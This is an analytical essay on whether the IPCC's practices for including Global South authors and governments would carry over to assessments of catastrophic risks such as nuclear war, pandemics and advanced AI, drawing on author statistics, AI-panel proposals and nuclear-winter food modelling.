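# Whether climate assessment's lessons about inclusion transfer to existential and AI risk

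## The climate panel, catastrophic risk and the question of transfer

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published climate research for governments and does no research of its own. Since 1988 it has appointed successive teams of scientists to review that research, and its member governments have endorsed the results. Such a review, written by appointed experts to inform policy without prescribing it, is called a scientific assessment. Over several decades the IPCC has also included a wider range of people in writing and checking its reports, partly by recruiting more authors from the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania). It has done this through inclusion mechanisms, which are rules or practices such as regional balance among authors.

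Some researchers want assessments of nuclear war, pandemics, extreme warming and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to follow the same path, while others doubt that the lesson carries over. Wider participation can bring in local knowledge, catch errors, expose value judgements, win acceptance from governments or build research capacity where it is short. A rule that achieved one of these aims for climate change may serve no purpose for a risk that nobody has yet observed, or it may need conditions, such as open evidence, that are missing. But these risks would affect people everywhere, so it is awkward to leave their assessment to experts from a few countries.

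### How an IPCC report is made

The Panel consists of governments. It oversees three Working Groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and adaptation to them, and ways of limiting it. Each has a Bureau of elected officers under two or more co-chairs. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations (outside bodies that the Panel admits to its sessions) and Bureau members nominate participants, and those the Bureau selects draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to produce the report and, if so, sets its scope, schedule and budget.

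Governments therefore shape a report before anyone starts writing it. The chapter *Governmental approval* describes how some of them have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in outlines, because oil producers wanted to direct attention elsewhere or because of unresolved disputes in the UN climate negotiations.

Governments and observer organisations then nominate coordinating lead authors, who run a chapter, lead authors, who write its parts, and review editors, who oversee the handling of criticism. The Working Group Bureau makes the selection and can add experts it knows through their publications, so a government cannot keep someone out merely by leaving them off its list. Each team should reflect the range of scientific views, mix newcomers with veterans, and take account of gender balance and geography. The rule sets a number only for geography, requiring at least one author, and normally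 two or more, from developing countries. The Bureau has to report to the Panel on how far it met these aims.

*Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) describes an institution that deliberately picks people with different biases and tries to reach agreement through their disagreements. The book draws on twelve meetings of lead authors and more than 200 interviews during the sixth assessment cycle. IPCC authors are unpaid.

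Lead authors work mainly from peer-reviewed and internationally available literature. They may use selected material that has not been peer-reviewed, or even published, but only if they can justify it and reviewers can obtain it. They must describe rival views that have significant scientific support. They also attach a standard expression of confidence to key findings. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that this expression reflects both the evidence and the agreement in the literature.

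Two rounds of review follow. Experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second, and each government sends a single integrated set of comments. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), authors must respond in writing to every comment on both drafts. The drafts are confidential until the work is finished, when the IPCC publishes them with the comments and responses, so outsiders can check whether and how a reviewer from a small country was answered.

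The last stage is unusual. Governments comment once more on the Summary for Policymakers, the short document at the front of the report, and then send delegates to a session where they go through it line by line with the scientists. Delegates may ask for changes, and the authors make sure that any change is scientifically sound and consistent with the chapters. The text passes when the participating countries agree on it. The IPCC (2024) reserves the word "approval" for this line-by-line process. Governments only "accept" the chapters, judging them comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating the wording, and the cover must carry the phrase "but not approved in detail". An intermediate procedure, "adoption", goes section by section and applies to the longer part of the Synthesis Report that closes each cycle. If the approved summary departs from a chapter, the authors may alter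 the chapter for consistency, but they must identify the changes in writing.

Authors can thus keep false statements out of the summary, but they cannot make governments accept true ones. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that Finland tried to add to the latest Synthesis Report that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out. O'Reilly and colleagues judge that such editing sometimes makes the text less clear but gives it an authority on which international climate negotiations can build. The stakes are high because approval is the "last chance to shape" the text, according to the chapter *The Politics of Approval*, and ministers, journalists and campaigners go on to use its sentences.

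Governments can also fail to agree at all. In October 2026 the Panel met in Addis Ababa and, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when to publish its next reports. Governments disagree over whether all three Working Groups should finish in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's review of collective progress. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India and Russia among the countries that favoured 2029 for two of the reports because, they argued, a compressed schedule would overload reviewers and governments. The group of Least Developed Countries wanted the science in time for the stocktake. Zambia thought both aims were possible if the Panel avoided overlapping reviews and gave developing countries more support.

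Both camps could appeal to inclusion, one to ask for time to take part and the other to ask for results that vulnerable countries could use. The session overran, and small delegations had trouble staying to the end. Four timetables were still under consideration, and *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that the IPCC set aside 1–3 December for an online continuation.

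### Existential and global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm to people across most of the world. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, a definition that goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Existential risks are the extreme cases of global catastrophic risk. A war that killed a tenth of humanity and left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

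There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophic risk. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, collected the thresholds in use. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses. The Global Challenges Foundation proposed the death of at least 10% of the world's population, and Luke Kemp and colleagues raised that to 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. All of these figures are somewhat arbitrary, but the choice changes which past events count as evidence. The 1918 influenza easily passes the ten-million mark but not the 10% standard, since even the highest estimate of 100 million deaths is 5.4% of the people then alive. Covid-19 falls much further short of 10%, which leaves Sundaram and Mani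 with the Black Death and a contested prehistoric population collapse.

Research that uses the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" forms a small field. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched the open bibliographic database OpenAlex for documents that mention either term and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by how many references they share, then discarded unrelated groups, such as those where "existential risk" referred to an illness. Ten clusters remained, including AI, climate change, pandemics, governance and food security. Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

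Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for around 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially, but few authors come from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About three-quarters of the authors are men, a skew that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had already criticised in 2021, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Many of those ten work, or worked, at a few institutes, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which has since closed. Jehn and colleagues note that this concentration makes it hard for researchers outside the two leading countries to enter the field.

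Sundaram and Mani found a similar pattern in a separate, cruder count of the English-language literature in the Scopus database. American and British authors appeared on 64.8% of publications, compared with 3.4% for South America, 3.6% for southern and south-eastern Asia and 1.1% for Africa. They knew of no institution in Asia or Africa devoted explicitly to these risks. Latin America has one, the think tank Riesgos Catastróficos Globales.

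Both counts measure who uses the vocabulary of existential risk rather than who understands the hazards. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own in the map by Jehn and colleagues, although scientists have studied it for about as long as they have studied human-made climate change. Sundaram and Mani add that much of the field's work circulates as reports, forum posts and shared documents, which such searches miss. The figures are therefore good evidence that self-described existential-risk research is narrow, but weaker evidence that an assessment of pandemics, for example, would be short of qualified people in Africa or Asia, because its organisers could look for epidemiologists who have never written the words "existential risk".

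Doubts about transfer rest on four claimed differences from climate change. People can observe climate damage where they live, while an engineered pandemic or an AI system out of human control might give no local warning before the harm was widespread. Some of the risks are speculative, because there is no past case from which to estimate how likely they are or how they would unfold. Expertise on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is concentrated in a few firms and countries. Some of the evidence is restricted because states classify it, companies keep it confidential or scientists think it too dangerous to spread. These differences do not apply equally to every risk, and extreme warming in particular already has a large, open literature.

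### Copy, adapt or reject

The best-known proposal to build an IPCC for another risk concerns AI. In October 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) called for an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote the article with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Their main argument was that lawmakers did not know what AI could do, how fast it was moving or where the worst risks lay, and had no impartial body to tell them. They admired the IPCC because it does no primary research and makes no policy proposals, and so avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role.

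Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) outlined the design more fully. Schmidt signed again, and the seven signatories also included Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. They wanted the panel to focus only on safety and security, with stable funding, no regulatory powers, and experts from around the world so that governments and companies everywhere would trust its findings.

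The signatories called the panel "inspired by" the IPCC, but they left out many of the IPCC's procedures. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted scientists in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats", which leaves little room for governments to approve a summary line by line, as they do for the IPCC. The outline has no counterpart to the IPCC's minimum of developing-country authors. It promises to protect corporate intellectual property in the hope that firms would share detailed information, whereas IPCC authors must rely on material that reviewers can inspect. The signatories kept the idea of one authoritative international body that makes assessments at regular intervals.

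Many governance researchers would rather adapt the model. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the think tank that also published the 2023 outline, take this view mainly because the IPCC's strengths conflict with one another. Including more parties wins political support but slows the work and makes a clear common purpose harder to keep. Relying on peer-reviewed work protects rigour but excludes the latest information, which AI companies hold privately. The researchers recommend several complementary bodies because no single one can meet all these demands. The United Nations would produce a periodic report with deep involvement from member states, much as the IPCC does, while other groups would work faster or more narrowly. A similar division has since emerged between the UN AI Panel and the separate International AI Safety Report.

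Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, adapts the model differently. He separates gathering evidence, which he thinks the International AI Safety Report does well, from forming a consensus about it, which he thinks nobody does. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest gathering of AI researchers, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, take on the task of forming consensus. He borrows open nominations, selection for expertise and balance, repeated discussion instead of votes, and calibrated language that records disagreement from the IPCC. But he wants a scientific conference to host the process, partly because he thinks governments' AI summits are too entangled in geopolitics for a consensus to form there.

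The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, rejects the IPCC as a model, mainly because it believes official consensus breeds conformity. In the institute's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, senior fellow James Broughel argued that international bodies marginalise sceptics and pressure scientists to conform. He thought this had led the IPCC to produce reports that dwell on risks and play down uncertainty and good news.

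In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, he also argued that governments can stack author teams with scientists who share their ideology. Governments do nominate authors, but the Bureau makes the selection and can choose people they did not nominate. He also feared that an AI panel might come to approve models before their release, which Suleyman and colleagues had expressly ruled out.

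His colleague Jessica Melugin, writing for Fox News, objected to the governments' involvement itself, arguing that political representatives who help to write the final text politicise what should be objective science. Her complaint applies much more to the summary than to the chapters, whose content remains the authors' responsibility. She objected more strongly in the case of AI. She argued that the United States is in a race with China and that European regulators have fined American technology companies heavily, and she saw no reason to expect either to judge those companies impartially on a global panel. For Melugin, each additional government brings another set of national interests into the assessment, whereas the Carnegie researchers count on government involvement to make its conclusions politically legitimate.

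## Why wider participation helped climate assessment

Melugin and the Carnegie researchers disagree about what each additional government brings to an assessment. The IPCC's record offers some evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on what wider participation was supposed to achieve. Five grounds for inclusion, or reasons why wider participation improves an assessment, apply to the IPCC: local knowledge, error-checking, values, acceptance and capacity.

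In *Participant Diversity*, the environmental sociologist Adam Standring finds two reasons behind the IPCC's efforts to diversify its authors. The substantive reason is that people with different experience notice problems and solutions that others miss, which covers local knowledge, error-checking and values. The instrumental reason is that a varied team makes the institution and its reports more credible, and so more likely to be accepted. Standring wants the IPCC to consider capacity-building as well, because some of its staff already choose authors partly to help them develop.

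### The five grounds

Local knowledge is what people know about a place because they live, work or do research there. It matters for climate change because the same warming does different damage in different places. The IPCC's reports on impacts therefore include chapters on individual regions, such as Africa and small islands. Much of the evidence these chapters need is missing from international journals. *Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations* (The Japan Times, 2021) reports that IPCC authors noted two problems that year. Studies from developing countries often lack peer review, are not available in English and cover only one country, which makes them hard to compare, and researchers tend to study regions that interest the Global North. An author from the region may know that a ministry or a local university holds a useful flood survey. For its sixth assessment,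 the IPCC began to consider such "grey literature", meaning work published outside academic journals, in languages other than English.

The IPCC has been slower to draw on oral knowledge. IIED (2026), a London research institute on environment and development, points out that Indigenous experts often know a place through long observation and oral tradition, and that this knowledge doesn't fit easily with quantitative modelling. Because the IPCC has almost no Indigenous lead authors, other scholars decide how its chapters frame the subject.

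Wider participation can expose mistakes and unexamined assumptions that a narrower group would share. The best-known IPCC example concerns the scenarios in its sixth assessment, which come from integrated assessment models. These models combine economic growth, energy use, land use and climate to show how the world could limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C. African Arguments' *Modelling injustice* describes how Tejal Kanitkar, of India's National Institute of Advanced Studies, and her colleagues examined 556 of the scenarios. In these, incomes and energy use in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia stayed low for decades, and the gap between rich and poor regions persisted into 2050. Kanitkar objected that the models allow technology to change radically but keep economic growth on its usual path. They also select the cheapest cuts, and a solar plant or a new forest usually costs less in a poor country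 than in a rich one. The scenarios therefore have Africa cutting emissions by 80% by 2030, compared with 50–55% in North America and Europe.

This example supports inclusion only indirectly, because Kanitkar's team published its analysis after the assessment came out. Yamina Saheb, a lead author of the sixth assessment's report on mitigation, said that authors from institutions in the modellers' own consortium dominated the chapter that assessed the scenarios. The IPCC had widened its authorship overall, but much less in this chapter, where an outsider might have caught the assumption. Kanitkar and her colleagues wrote that the shortage of modellers from the Global South might not be the critical reason for the lack of equity, but the shortage persists. Pielke, in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, a blog post critical of how climate research is governed, estimates that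 about fifteen institutions, and mainly two in Austria and Germany, produce the emissions scenarios for the next assessment.

A modeller could reply that a least-cost pathway shows only where cuts are cheapest, not who should pay for them. The dispute is then about values, which evidence alone cannot settle. India argues that countries that grew rich on fossil fuels should make the biggest cuts. Some industrialised countries want India and China, now among the largest emitters, to make ambitious cuts too. In *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), Thiagarajan Jayaraman, who represents India at the IPCC, complains that its reports have sometimes "simply ducked" equity. More participants cannot establish which division of effort is fair, but they can press authors to state which one a scenario assumes, as Kanitkar does when she calls for models with open assumptions.

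At the IPCC's first session, in 1988, developing countries wanted the panel to treat climate change as a question of development as well as a technical one. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) recount this in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, a study of lessons from the IPCC for a new panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR), the ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them.

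Wider participation can increase acceptance, meaning the readiness of governments and others to rely on an assessment. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, told critics that many countries "simply do not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". Taking part also spreads the findings, because officials who have to comment on a draft learn what is in it. Erlend Hermansen, one of the researchers whom Hughes and colleagues consulted, thinks this gives their government a sense of ownership.

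Governments still rely on the IPCC even while they quarrel over it. In a draft text from COP31, the UN climate summit in November 2026, they called its work the most robust and complete assessment of climate science and encouraged more scientific contributions from every region (ABC Color, *La COP31 blinda el trabajo del IPCC*, 2026). When the Panel's suspended session resumed in December, members settled the 2027 budget but could not agree on when the reports would appear (Øvrebø, *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*, 2026). Taking part does not guarantee acceptance. The United States had more authors in the sixth assessment than any other country, 74 out of 721, and was the IPCC's biggest funder, yet it left the organisation in January 2026.

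Capacity is the ability of people and institutions to do research and contribute to later assessments. The IPCC has no formal duty to build it, but two of its Working Groups introduced "chapter scientists" in the fifth assessment, assistants who supported the authors while learning how an assessment works and meeting researchers from abroad. It also spent its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize money on scholarships for researchers from developing countries.

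Authors also report benefits. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) cites a survey by the IPCC's task group on gender, in which 93% of respondents said they had learned from the work and 80% said they had made professional connections. But only 533 of the 1,520 people contacted replied, and 9% of the replies came from Africa. Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired the Working Group on impacts, told Tandon that the authors with the fewest resources tended to drop off as the sixth cycle dragged on, and that IPCC work could be a real burden for some people.

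### Who writes the reports

The first assessment, published in 1990, had around 100 authors, and by Tandon's count 11% of them worked in the Global South. That share has since risen considerably, but published figures for a single assessment can differ by as much as nine percentage points because they measure different things.

| Assessment | Authors selected | Authors from developing countries, in a study in the journal *Climate* | Authors at institutions in the Global South, in Carbon Brief's analyses | Authors from developing countries and economies in transition, in the IPCC's count |
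|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 831 | 31% | – | – |
| Sixth | 721 | 35% | 38% | 44% |
| Seventh | 664 | – | 42% | 51% |

The IPCC's own figures, reported in MeteoWeb's *Clima, l’IPCC conclude la selezione degli autori per il settimo rapporto* (2025), are higher than the others because they include "economies in transition", mostly former communist countries. Each series shows an increase, but comparing the 31% for the fifth assessment with the 51% for the seventh would exaggerate it, because the two figures use different definitions. Between the sixth and seventh assessments, the share rose by four points on Carbon Brief's measure and seven on the IPCC's.

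Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that 280 of the assessment's authors, or 42%, work at institutions in the Global South, but that half of all the authors are citizens of Global South countries. The gap arises because more scientists move north than south. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work abroad. In contrast, 13 authors work at Saudi institutions, but only five authors are Saudi citizens. Tandon uses institutions for comparisons over time because the IPCC did not record citizenship in its earlier reports.

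Whether to count authors by institution or by citizenship depends on the purpose. Institution matters more for capacity, because an author's skills and contacts are more likely to stay where the author works. Citizenship may matter more for acceptance, if a government cares whether its own nationals took part. For local knowledge, both are rough proxies. The country an author applies through can also affect their chances of selection. The French office that handles nominations warned Saheb, who holds French and Algerian citizenship and works in Paris, that competition would be extremely tough and advised her to apply through Algeria, which successfully nominated her.

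The Global South's share of authors can grow without its poorest countries gaining a larger share. Standring found that countries classed by the World Bank as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14% of authors in the sixth assessment. The seventh has around 70 authors from Africa, compared with 114 from Britain and the United States combined. Global South governments also disagree about what inclusion requires, as the dispute over the timetable showed. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) quotes Adao Soares Barbosa, chair of the Least Developed Countries group, calling delay a betrayal of Global South solidarity.

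### Influence as against headcount

In *Adverse Climate*, 21 current and former IPCC authors from about 20 countries, led by the climate scientist Shobha Maharaj, argue that being on the author list does not ensure being heard. The essay draws on their experience of the sixth assessment, mainly in the Working Group on impacts. They describe barriers facing authors from the Global South, people of colour, women, early-career scientists, non-native English speakers and people outside academia. By their account, the group sidelined contributions from the Global South even when the discussion was about supposedly objective science, and often accepted other forms of knowledge only after Western scientific methods had confirmed them. They fear that reforms that leave these habits unchanged will become tokenism.

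In the *FAQs* accompanying the essay, the group warns against complacency over the 51% figure for the seventh assessment. It wants an ombudsperson, fairer access to resources and more transparent selection of authors introduced together, because diversity training achieves little by itself. Several members of the group are writing the next assessment and say they want to strengthen the IPCC. A year earlier, Caretta and Maharaj (2024) had made a similar point from their own experience as authors in *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*.

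Testimony from authors who share a concern can show that such treatment happens, but not how often. The gender task group's survey gives a rough idea. Only 65% of respondents agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully, and 76% agreed that colleagues respected people who did not speak or write English well.

Some of the causes are mundane. Hughes and colleagues report that coordinating lead authors from rich countries often have a research assistant to compile the literature, while those from developing countries often have none. In the fifth assessment, some developing-country authors in the mitigation working group had to ask colleagues for papers behind paywalls. When the sixth assessment moved online during the pandemic, poor internet connections cut some authors off altogether. Authors who drop out are still listed on the chapter, so official headcounts probably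 overstate how much of the writing people from poorer countries did.

Governments participate unevenly in the IPCC. Of its 195 members, roughly 120 attend plenary sessions, but Hughes and colleagues estimate that only about 40 are actively involved in decisions and approvals. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions to pay for delegates and scientists from developing countries to attend, and delegates with funded tickets may have to go home when a session overruns. Standring warns that when an institution values diversity mainly as a source of credibility, it treats meeting the numbers as a formality and doesn't ask what the new participants were meant to add.

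### Whether participation changed the findings

Participation rose by every count, but it is much harder to show that this changed what the IPCC concluded. Some of the content certainly changed. Ko Barrett, then an IPCC vice-chair, told Inside Climate News, in *Latest IPCC Report Marks Progress on Climate Justice*, that the word "justice" did not appear in the 2014 Summary for Policymakers. The 2022 report found that floods, droughts and storms had killed 15 times as many people per event in highly vulnerable regions, particularly in Africa, Asia, small islands and Central and South America. The seventh assessment will have a new chapter on addressing irreversible harm, a subject that matters to many developing countries.

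More varied authorship may have contributed to these changes, but over the same period researchers also published far more on vulnerability, and governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Governments also approve the outline of each report, so they may deserve more credit for new chapters than the authors do. Similarly, the IPCC had to assess the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C after negotiators adopted it. In such cases wider participation mainly changes the questions being assessed, which is still valuable if the old questions neglected whole regions.

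Including more authors from developing countries does not seem to improve an assessment by itself. Their share rose between the fifth and sixth assessments, but the sixth still relied on scenarios in which poor regions stayed poor. One contributor quoted by Standring thought that half a dozen white European men could write a good report on any aspect of climate change, but that it would have a fraction of the impact. This is one person's opinion, and it ignores what such a team might overlook. But it fits the other evidence, which more strongly supports the claim that wider participation made the reports more accepted than the claim that it made them more accurate. Researchers could test the effect on findings more directly by tracing which changes began with reviewers from underrepresented countries, because the IPCC publishes its drafts with every reviewer's comment and the authors' response.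 Standring and Tandon instead count authors and draw on accounts of their experience.

### The argument for transfer

Transfer is the use of an inclusion mechanism from climate assessment for another risk. People who recommend it rely on an argument with three premises:

1. In climate assessment, the mechanism helped by serving a particular ground.
2. It can serve that ground only under certain conditions.
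3. Those conditions hold for the other risk.

If all three conditions hold, the mechanism should serve the same purpose for the other risk. If the evidence shows only that participation rose, the case for copying the mechanism is weak, however similar the two risks are. Organisers may be able to create a missing condition, for example by paying for travel or journal access. If they can't, they lose that reason for copying the mechanism, though they may have another. For example, a rule on regional balance might win acceptance even if it adds no local knowledge.

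Regional chapters help climate assessment by bringing in local knowledge, although the support for this comes more from known gaps in the literature than from any measured improvement. These chapters are useful only if the harm varies from place to place and local people have been able to observe it or something close to it. Authors must also be able to obtain the observations, reviewers must be able to check them, and the region needs experts with the time and resources to write. Climate change clearly meets the conditions about harm but only partly meets those about records and authors, which is why the IPCC admits grey literature and tries to arrange access to journals.

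Antimicrobial resistance looks similar to climate change because drug use and resistant infections differ between countries, and hospitals and laboratories can observe the infections now. Records will be thin where laboratories are scarce, so a panel on resistance would need remedies like those the IPCC uses. With those remedies, the case for regional chapters carries over. The case would be weaker for a pathogen that nobody has yet released, because no region could report its effects, although local experts could still describe how well their hospitals might cope.

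Hughes and colleagues are similarly careful about which lessons they draw for the resistance panel, limiting themselves to two for a panel at the design stage: those who must act on the findings should be involved, and low- and middle-income countries should be able to participate meaningfully. Hannah Hughes has studied the IPCC since 2008. For this project, the team invited 28 participants and researchers to roundtables and interviews, and 14 took part. They also presented a draft at a workshop in Lagos and revised it afterwards.

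The new panel's designers must decide whether governments are the main users of knowledge about resistance before deciding whether the panel should be intergovernmental, rather than assume it should be because the IPCC is. Some of those consulted thought that government approval of the outline and review of the drafts would secure enough support without line-by-line approval of a summary. That would keep much of the benefit of government acceptance and let the authors decide the final text.

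IPCC nominations go through a national contact, usually in an environment ministry or weather service. According to the study, only half of the contacts in developing countries nominated anyone for the fourth assessment, compared with more than 90% in developed countries. A rule on regional balance achieves little if the office responsible for nominations makes none. The choice of parent organisation for the resistance panel would affect which ministry handles nominations, and therefore who hears about the panel. Hughes and colleagues advise looking beyond the IPCC to its counterpart for biodiversity for ways to include Indigenous people, because the IPCC is still learning how to do this.

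The study covers the IPCC much more thoroughly than resistance. It does not check systematically whether each condition holds for resistant infections, and it relies on people who know the IPCC well and may view it favorably. It recommends that the new panel remain able to revise its own rules, a sensible precaution because the third premise is largely untested.

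## Whether catastrophic harms can be observed locally

The case for regional chapters in climate assessments rests on local knowledge, and sceptics doubt that this case applies to global catastrophes. They argue that climate change harms particular places, so people there hold evidence that others lack, but no global catastrophe has happened anywhere, so nobody holds such evidence about one. If both claims are true, recruiting authors from many regions would seem to add no local knowledge to an assessment of nuclear war or advanced AI, although it might still help in other ways.

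The premise that climate change can be observed locally is truer of the damage than of the climate itself. A farmer may know which fields flood, but nobody can work out from one valley how much the planet warms when greenhouse gas concentrations double. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, reports that the IPCC's sixth assessment put the likely figure at 2.5–4°C. Local evidence is also scarcer for higher levels of warming. Temperatures 6°C above the pre-industrial level last occurred about 50 million years ago, long before humans existed. Kemp cites a study in which fewer than 10% of the mentions of warming in IPCC reports concerned 3°C or more, although over 60% of the IPCC authors in a survey by the journal *Nature* expected at least that much by 2100. Observers today can report how their region copes with current heat, but they have to extrapolate to extreme warming,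 as everyone else does.

The premise about catastrophes is roughly true of living memory, but the conclusion depends on simplifying a catastrophe to a single event that people either have or haven't seen.

### Four parts of a risk

The IPCC's sixth assessment divided risk into four parts, and Kemp applies the same scheme to catastrophes. The hazard is the event or process that can do harm, such as a drought or a virus. Exposure is the presence of people, crops or buildings in its path. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard harms them. Response is what people do about the hazard, which can reduce the damage or add to it. For example, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would cool the planet, but if a war or a pandemic stopped the spraying, decades of warming could arrive within a few years.

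Kemp's example of the Maya city-state of Caracol shows why the other parts matter. Caracol went through two similar droughts, so rainfall alone doesn't explain why it survived the earlier one with few signs of breakdown while the later one coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality were dividing the city when the later drought struck.

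Even if a catastrophic hazard can't be observed locally, the systems it would affect can be. Nobody has seen a nuclear winter, but the farms, grain stores and hospitals it would strain already exist, and the people who run them know things about them that a distant modeller may not. So the sceptics' conclusion doesn't follow, even if both their premises are true. How much local knowledge adds depends on how much regional differences in these systems affect the outcome, and on whether outsiders could learn about those differences from published data.

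### Food supplies after a nuclear war

The climatic effects of a nuclear war would reach countries that took no part in it. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight for years. In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues estimated how much food each country would have left in six scenarios. These range from a war between India and Pakistan that uses 100 weapons and produces 5 million tonnes of soot to a war between Russia and the United States and its allies that uses 4,400 weapons and produces 150 million tonnes.

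The researchers used a climate model to estimate how each amount of soot would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They put these changes into a model of maize, rice, soybean and wheat harvests and another of sea fishing. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and would eat their stores in the first year, then calculated how much food each would have in the second. The table gives the change in available food calories compared with 2010, if countries give people half of the grain that livestock now eat.

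| Country | 5 million tonnes of soot | 47 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | −2.1% | −81.5% | −99.6% |
| France | +58.8% | +10.8% | −99.0% |
| India | −1.4% | −17.8% | −65.0% |
| Pakistan | −1.4% | −16.0% | −83.6% |
| United States | +70.8% | −78.9% | −99.1% |
| World | +13.5% | −36.7% | −77.1% |

How much food people lose depends heavily on where they live. In the 47-million-tonne scenario, India and Pakistan are the countries at war, but the cooling cuts food calories by less than a fifth in each of them and by about four-fifths in China. These figures exclude destroyed roads, fallout and other direct damage, which would probably matter more in the countries at war. The loss also depends on how people respond. If Americans kept feeding their livestock as before, the United States would lose 11.2% of its calories in the mildest scenario instead of gaining 70.8%.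 Xia and colleagues estimate that 255 million people would be without food by the end of the second year in that scenario, and more than 5 billion in the worst.

Several of the study's simplifications concern things that local experts know. The team modelled four crops and assumed that all others would decline by the same average amount, although many African countries depend heavily on cassava, yams, sorghum or millet. They left out inland fishing and did not model farmers switching to hardier varieties. They also relied on national figures, which they acknowledge may hide large inequalities within countries. They warn that African and Middle Eastern countries would suffer badly if exporters stopped selling, but none of the ten authors listed an institution in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia.

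Later studies pay more attention to adaptation. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues modelled the worst scenario month by month in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (2024). Without food trade or any adaptation, 15% of the world's minimum calorie needs could be met. Rationing stored food, cutting waste and feeding people before using crops for animals and biofuels raised this to 51%. Adding foods that need less sunlight or warmth, such as seaweed and sugar made from wood, raised it to 68%, and also continuing trade raised it to 109%. These are best cases, since the model ignores continuing conflict and economic collapse. Most of the authors also work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which exists to plan for such events.

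Rivers and colleagues caution that their results for single countries are less accurate than their global ones because national data are worse. They still conclude from these data that, without trade, the new foods would reach Nigeria too late to prevent much of the starvation, because the country has a late growing season and small food stocks. An outsider could find some of this in published statistics, but would be less likely to know how much grain households store privately or whether a village would eat an unfamiliar food.

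The results of two other modelling studies depend on similar details. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) estimates that changing which crops grow where could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* found that planting maize varieties suited to the colder seasons could raise production by 10% over the recovery. Either change would require farmers to have the right seed and be willing to plant it, and agronomists in each region are best placed to judge whether those conditions would be met.

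Assessments of a single country can go further. The New Zealand study *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* assumes that all trade stops, and it leaves out food awaiting export because it is mostly milk products and frozen meat, which would not last. The UN's scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war could ask national experts for similar corrections. They would matter most for the milder scenarios and for the tropics. When a model projects that a country would lose 99% of its food, better local figures can't change the conclusion much.

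### Outbreaks and a panel on pandemics

Pandemics are an in-between case because nearby clinicians and laboratories usually see the initial outbreak first, but the global catastrophe comes later and may be far worse than anything they saw. In November 2021, laboratories in Botswana and South Africa, both middle-income countries, identified a heavily mutated variant of the Covid-19 virus. South Africa quickly reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO), which named it Omicron. Many governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa, although the variant had already spread elsewhere.

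The laboratories could find Omicron because they already had the equipment and staff to sequence viruses and were looking for variants of a known disease. Their discovery is therefore weaker evidence that a poorer country would spot the first cases of an unknown disease. It also shows that a country can suffer for reporting what it finds.

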